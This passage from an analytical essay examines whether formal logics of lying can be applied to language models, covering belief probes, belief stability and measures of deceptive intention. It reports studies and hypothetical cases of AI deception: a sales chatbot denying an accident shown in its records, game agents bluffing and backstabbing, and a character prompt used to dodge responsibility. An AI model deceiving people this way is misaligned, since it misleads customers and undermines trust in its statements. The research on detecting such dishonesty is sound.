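Sakama and colleagues call logical omniscience an important limitation of their work and leave a more expressive logic of dishonesty to future work. A single search of preprints found no definition of lying based on explicit belief, though one may exist. The programs written in Jason come closest, because a plan for lying checks whether a sentence is on the agent's stored list of beliefs.

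An obvious way to adapt LIE is to replace belief with explicit belief, and C_ab σ with a new operator, Say_ab σ, which covers only the sentence a utters and not its consequences:

Say_ab σ ∧ Exp_a ¬σ ∧ I_a Exp_b σ

With belief bases, this gives the right results for the sudoku. If a has stored "the corner is a 4" and says so, she isn't lying. If she has also stored "the corner isn't a 7" and tells b that it is a 7, she is lying. A similar change to the definition of withholding covers the seller with the folder, who has stored ¬p, never says it, and intends b not to believe it explicitly.

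But a liar can now escape the definition by rephrasing. Suppose the seller has stored ¬p and says "it isn't true that this car has been in an accident", which is ¬¬p. To count as lying, she would need to have stored ¬¬¬p, and she hasn't. If the definition used implicit disbelief, Imp_a ¬σ, she would count as lying, but so would the honest solver who got the corner wrong.

Limiting the number of steps in an agent's reasoning doesn't solve this problem. The seller needs only one step to get from ¬p to ¬¬¬p, but an absent-minded seller who has stored g and g → ¬p also needs only one step to get to ¬p. Because she has never connected the two facts, the second seller may honestly say that the car is sound.

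Frames of mind do distinguish these sellers. Anyone who explicitly believes ¬p also explicitly believes every sentence equivalent to it, so rephrasing doesn't help the liar. The absent-minded seller can believe g in one frame and g → ¬p in another without explicitly believing ¬p. She can also believe p in a third frame, which makes her sincere. But a seller who believes p in one frame and ¬p in another would be lying and sincere at once. Lying by asserting a tautology would also still be impossible.

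## Why these logics are seldom applied to trained models

Suppose the seller is a language model that answers customers on a dealership's website. Its instructions, or prompt, include the dealership's records, which show that the car has been in an accident. Customer b asks about accidents, and the model replies that there has never been one. To decide whether it lied, one has to check the definition:

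LIE_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

The transcript shows what the model communicated to b, but not what it believes or intends. For human sellers, the logician stipulated both by drawing the arrows. The principles of KD45 only relate an agent's beliefs to one another, so they can't be used to determine which beliefs a network has, or whether it has any.

### What would count as a network's belief

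To find out whether a person thinks P more likely than Q, a researcher can offer her a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. They doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, so they recommend looking inside the network, where researchers can read and alter every number it computes. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that uses some of the numbers computed while the network processes a sentence to output whether the network treats the sentence as true.

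Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for counting what a probe finds as a belief. A network can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs are mostly true on subjects the model should know about |
| Coherence | They are consistent, survive rewording and extend to "and", "or" and "not" |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading them works across subjects |
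| Use | The network relies on them in working out its output |

Accuracy, coherence and use are each insufficient alone to show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Such a probe is useless for a definition that depends on B_a ¬σ, the speaker's belief that σ is false. A probe trained only for coherence might detect what most Westerners believe instead of what is true, since both are roughly consistent. Whether the model uses what the probe finds is the hardest to test. Researchers can change the internal values that seem to encode truth and see whether the model's answers get worse, but a deceptive model would benefit from true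 beliefs as much as an honest one and behave quite differently.

The coherence requirement roughly covers principles K and D. None of the four requirements corresponds to principle 4 or 5, so a network could meet them all without having any beliefs about its own beliefs. In BIC, a liar always believes that she is lying, but that result would not carry over to such a network.

### Answers that change with the wording

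Coherence fails for a fair number of questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions, each in six wordings. On average, 70–85% of the questions received the same answer every time, and the rest received two, three or four different answers. If the dealership's model says "no accidents" to one wording of b's question and "one accident" to another, it isn't clear that either B_a p or B_a ¬p is true of it.

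Average scores can hide changes in a model's individual answers when questions are reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording changed the share of answers given each of three grades by at most 3.1 percentage points in any of six models. But many individual answers could have changed, with changes in opposite directions cancelling out. The paper therefore also reports "reliable accuracy", which counts a question only if the model answers every wording correctly.

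Some evidence suggests that models can be stable under rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models to choose, for example, whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. On 262 questions, rewording made no statistically reliable difference to how often four models put subjects like the dog first. The paper warns that other rewordings might have an effect. It also compares averages and tests choices between outcomes, so it is weak evidence about whether a model's factual beliefs are stable.

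### Degrees of confidence

Belief in KD45 is all or nothing, whereas probes and networks produce probabilities. The simplest way to connect the two is the Lockean thesis, under which an agent believes any proposition to which she assigns a probability above some threshold.

Suppose the threshold for belief is 90%, and the seller has a checklist of 28 parts. She is 92% confident that each part is sound, and the parts are independent. She believes each part is sound, so she is sincere when she says so of any one of them. But the probability that all 28 are sound is 0.92^28, or about 9.7%, which leaves a 90.3% chance that at least one is faulty. She therefore believes that at least one is faulty, and if she says "all 28 are sound", wanting b to believe it, she lies. This can't happen in BIC, where a conjunction of sincere statements is always sincere.

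Hannes Leitgeb's stricter account requires an agent's confidence in a belief to stay above the threshold if she learns anything she doesn't already disbelieve. The seller thinks there is about a 15% chance that at least one of the first two parts is faulty, which is too high for her to disbelieve it. If she learned that at least one was faulty, her confidence that the first part is sound would fall to about 48%. So on Leitgeb's account she never believed that the first part was sound.

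Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned Leitgeb's test into a measurement. Their probe sorts statements into true, false and neither, the same division that distinguishes truthful statements, lies and bluffs. For each belief, they then calculated how many of the model's other beliefs and open questions would leave it above the threshold. A model may be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

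In tests of 12 models on three subjects, beliefs about the locations of cities were the most stable, with a median score of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them, even after matching for confidence. A model that tells b the truth and then gives in when he objects may therefore have changed its belief, in which case its second answer isn't a lie.

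The threshold in this study is very low for a theory of lying. Dies and colleagues set it at the lowest probability of truth that the probe gave to any statement it classified as true, which could be barely over a third with three categories. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related method that changes the boundary of truth. It relabels some statements that are neither true nor false as true, retrains the probe, and counts how many of the model's earlier beliefs are lost.

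### What a network intends

The last part of the definition, I_a B_b σ, requires the model to intend b to believe σ. Researchers have tried several substitutes for a direct measure of this intention. One is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. According to *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, it is uncertain whether such text amounts to genuine intention. Another is to assign the intention in the prompt, for instance by telling a model to hide its role in order to win a game. This specifies the model's goal, but it can't show whether models deceive people without being told to.

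Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tried to infer intention from patterns of error. They gave models a list of who could contact whom and asked whether a message could get from one person to another. In some problems the chain of contacts was complete, so the answer was yes, and in others a link was missing. They calculated two scores:

- The "deceptive intention" score compares accuracy on the two kinds of problem by taking the logarithm of their ratio. A model that got 95% of the complete chains right and 60% of the broken ones would score about 0.46. Wu and colleagues also asked each question in reverse, to cancel out any preference for the word "yes".
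- The "deceptive behaviour" score is the probability that a model gets a long problem wrong but a shorter version of it right. They treat the easy answer as the model's belief and the hard answer as what it chose to express.

In most of the 16 models, the two scores rose together as the problems got harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score alone shows deception, but consider high values of both to be strong evidence of it. However, a model could score high on both without intending anything. It might lose track of long chains and assume by default that the missing links exist, and so get the long broken chains wrong and the short ones right. The scores also don't involve a hearer, although the intention in LIE is about what the hearer will believe.

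A more direct test, based on the formula, would be to tell the dealership's model that b has already read the accident report and see whether it still denies the accident. If it does, the denial probably wasn't meant to convince him. If it stops, its answer depends on what b can be brought to believe, which is at least part of intending to convince him.

### Whose belief it is

Prompts often give a model a role, and then it isn't obvious which agent "a" in B_a refers to. In Milkowski and Weninger's games of *Among Us*, one language model played every character. If a is the network, the liar and the hearers are the same agent, and in BIC a rationally balanced agent can't lie to itself. So a has to be something narrower, such as one copy of the model with its own prompt, or the character it plays.

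If the logic is applied to the character a model plays, belief is easy to determine. In Among Us, for example, the game records that an impostor was in Electrical, so he is lying if he says he was in Medbay. But this doesn't show that the model lied, just as a character's lie in a play doesn't make the actor a liar.

The choice of what a stands for matters more when the hearer is not part of the role-play. Suppose the dealership's prompt contains the accident records but also tells the model to play Honest Al, a salesman who is convinced that all his cars are sound. Al sincerely tells b that the car has never been in an accident. If a is the character, nobody has lied to b about the car, although b is a real customer who may lose money. A dealership could then avoid every accusation of lying by writing a character who believes whatever it wants customers to believe. For b's purposes, a has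 to be the system that had access to the records, or the dealership that wrote the prompt.

### Writing the formulas by hand

Someone also has to translate the conversation into formulas. The two-world model of the car worked because a person had decided that only p mattered. A real sales conversation raises many questions, and the modeller would have to supply both a's and b's arrows for all of them. The sentences are often hard to translate too. When a trained model in the tests by Liang and colleagues described two accidents as a "minor cosmetic history", it was debatable which σ it had communicated, and whether it lied depends on the answer.

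### Defining deception by its effects

The survey *AI Deception* avoids the problem of intention by defining deception through its results. A sender's signal counts as deceptive if it leads the receiver to form a belief and act on it, and three conditions hold:

1. The action benefits the sender, or could do so.
2. The action is a reasonable response to the belief.
3. The belief differs from what the sender believes, even if the belief happens to be true.

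The definition gives different verdicts from LIE in several of the car seller's cases:

| Case | LIE | The survey's definition |
|---|---|---|
| She lies, but b notices the new welds and walks away | Lie | Not deceptive |
| She winks as she says it, but b misses the wink and buys | Not a lie | Deceptive |
| She admits the car is unsafe, and b distrusts her so much that he buys it | Not a lie | Deceptive |
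| She mixed up the papers and thinks a sound car has crashed, tells b it is sound, and he buys | Lie | Deceptive |

The first two differences are to be expected when a definition of deceiving replaces a definition of lying. The third is a drawback, because the definition holds an honest seller responsible for b's perverse reaction. Lies that benefit only the hearer are also hard to classify. A doctor who hides bad news to spare her patient deceives him under this definition only if his peace of mind counts as a benefit to her. To apply the first condition to a trained model, one would similarly have to decide what counts as a benefit to the model.

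The definition also still relies on mental states. It omits I_a, but its third condition compares b's belief with the sender's, so applying it to a language model still requires B_a. Elsewhere the survey describes deception as causing beliefs that are false or depart from reality. That version requires only the facts about the car, but it classifies the seller with the wrong papers differently, because b's belief that her car is sound is true.

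*AI Deception* suggests three observable signs that distinguish deception from hallucination, which is content a model makes up through error. A deceptive signal becomes more likely as it benefits the sender more, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver does. These tests are useful, don't require a probe, and are more than many researchers offer. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

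### Comparing declarations with moves

Another way round the problem is to have agents announce what they are going to do, and then check whether they do it. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, did this with 20 agents, all run by the model gpt-5-mini. The agents built up industry and armies, which used up a shared environment, and could attack their neighbours. In most of the main runs, each agent could announce whom it would attack on the next turn, if anyone. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did:

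| Announcement | Next move | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | Honest peace |
| Attack on agent 1 | Attack on agent 1 | Honest threat |
| Attack on agent 1 | No attack | Bluff |
| Attack on agent 1 | Attack on agent 2 | Diversion |
| No attack | Attack on agent 1 | Backstab |

By this measure, 44% of announcements were dishonest when the prompt did not give permission to lie, and 65% were dishonest when it did. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34%. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%. When agents were shown how truthful their neighbours had been, backstabs became even rarer, but the overall rate of dishonesty stayed about the same.

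Bhandary and colleagues chose this measure to avoid inferring deception from the models' written reasoning. But a false announcement satisfies LIE only if the agent believed, when it made the announcement, that it wouldn't attack agent 1. Agents could see their neighbours' resources at the start of each turn, so one that sincerely announced an attack might have called it off after its target built a larger army. Some of the 44% may therefore be changes of plan.

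Changes of plan are less likely to explain the rise to 65%, since agents had reasons to reconsider their plans with or without permission to lie. But that permission might have made them more willing to drop plans they had announced sincerely. Asking each agent privately for its plan when it makes its announcement would help separate the two explanations, though it would again raise the question of whether a model's written plan matches its intention.

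The clearest lie in the experiment came from the researchers, who told the agents that green energy could restore the environment. They knew that it couldn't in this game, and they wanted to see how the agents would act on the false belief. The definition of lying is easy to apply here because the researchers published their own beliefs and intentions.

### Epistemic logic as a source of test questions

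Searches of preprints found no study that applied BIC or the logic of lying announcements to a trained model's own statements, but the searches were too limited to show that none exists. Researchers have, however, used dynamic epistemic logic to test and improve language models' theory of mind.

*MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) generated problems in dynamic epistemic logic and translated them into English. A simple problem might be: "Ann and Bob can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Someone announces that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. Bob's is clean. Does Ann now know that hers is muddy?" She does, and a program can compute this from a possible-worlds model. The correct answers therefore don't depend on human judgement, and the program can generate as many new problems as needed, so a language model can't have memorised them. Sileo and Lernould found that larger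 models did not consistently do better than chance, though GPT-4 did clearly better than the others. These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models.

*DEL-ToM* (2025) uses the logic to check a model's reasoning. It breaks a story into a series of belief updates, such as what Bob believes after Ann leaves the room. A second model, trained on examples generated with the logic, scores several candidate series from the language model, and the system uses the highest-scoring one. The researchers report that this improves the language model's answers without retraining it. A survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), also lists a system called ToM-LM that passes the reasoning to an external symbolic program. The work continues in *Mind the Perspective*, a 2026 paper on recursive reasoning about other minds that cites both MindGames and DEL-ToM.

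These uses avoid the obstacles because B_a applies to Ann and Bob, whose beliefs follow from the story, and the language model only answers questions about them. The same method could cover lies. After a lies to b in the car sale, the logic implies that a believes that b believes her, so "Does the seller think the buyer believes her?" has a computable answer. Such questions would test whether a model understands lying, not whether it lies.

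### Labelling what agents say

Speech act theory, which underlies the operator C_ab and the message types of the FIPA standard, has been applied more directly to trained models. FIPA's designers fixed the message types in advance, but agents that run on language models write ordinary sentences, which have to be classified afterwards. Milkowski and Weninger used another language model, Gemini, to classify statements from the *Among Us* games. They first compared its labels with two people's labels on 50 statements. On the type of speech act, the two people agreed with each other 72% of the time, and Gemini agreed with them equally often. On the type of deception, the people agreed with each other 73% of the time, and Gemini agreed with them 86% of the time.

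Gemini classified 98% of the statements as directives, but its speech-act labels often changed between runs. When Milkowski and Weninger ran the classifier three times on all 34,882 statements, only 40.9% received the same speech-act label each time. Over half of the statements were therefore classified as directives even though at least one run had labelled them differently. The deception labels were more consistent, with 87.2% of statements receiving the same one each time. Of the deceptive statements, 91.2% were vague or evasive and 2.2% were false.

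If most of the statements are directives, LIE hardly applies to these conversations. A directive such as "Let's all check Electrical next" is neither true nor false, so there is no σ for the speaker to disbelieve. Yet an impostor who has left a body in Medbay can mislead the others by saying it.

### The logics as a standard of honesty

One defense of these logics is that they are not theories of how speakers work. LIE defines lying for any kind of speaker, just as the rules of chess define checkmate without describing how a player chooses her moves. On this view, the difficulty of determining what a network believes is a problem for the people who study networks and does not count against the definition.

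The defence is partly right. The definition lists what an experiment has to control, and some experiments would have been easier to interpret if they had followed it. Liang and colleagues controlled what their shopping assistant had been told, so anyone who assumes it believed this can tell its lies from its bluffs without looking inside the network. The sustainability game recorded the agents' announcements and moves but not what they believed when they made the announcements, which the definition also requires.

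A transcript doesn't show whether agent a believes σ is false (B_a ¬σ), whereas a chessboard shows checkmate. The same objection was made to FIPA's rule that agents may only inform others of what they believe. A standard also has to classify statements correctly. In BIC, agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so an honest mistake in a sudoku counts as a lie. Language models also make honest mistakes in reasoning, which BIC could misclassify in the same way.

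If a model's answer depends on how b phrases his question, the model may have no settled belief for the definition to apply to, which is a different problem from having a belief that is hard to discover. A defender could reply that a model without a settled belief has no opinion, so its statement is a bluff. This reply is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence. If the dealership's model would have answered another phrasing differently, it was bluffing when it told b about the accident, even though its statement was true and it had the records in its prompt.
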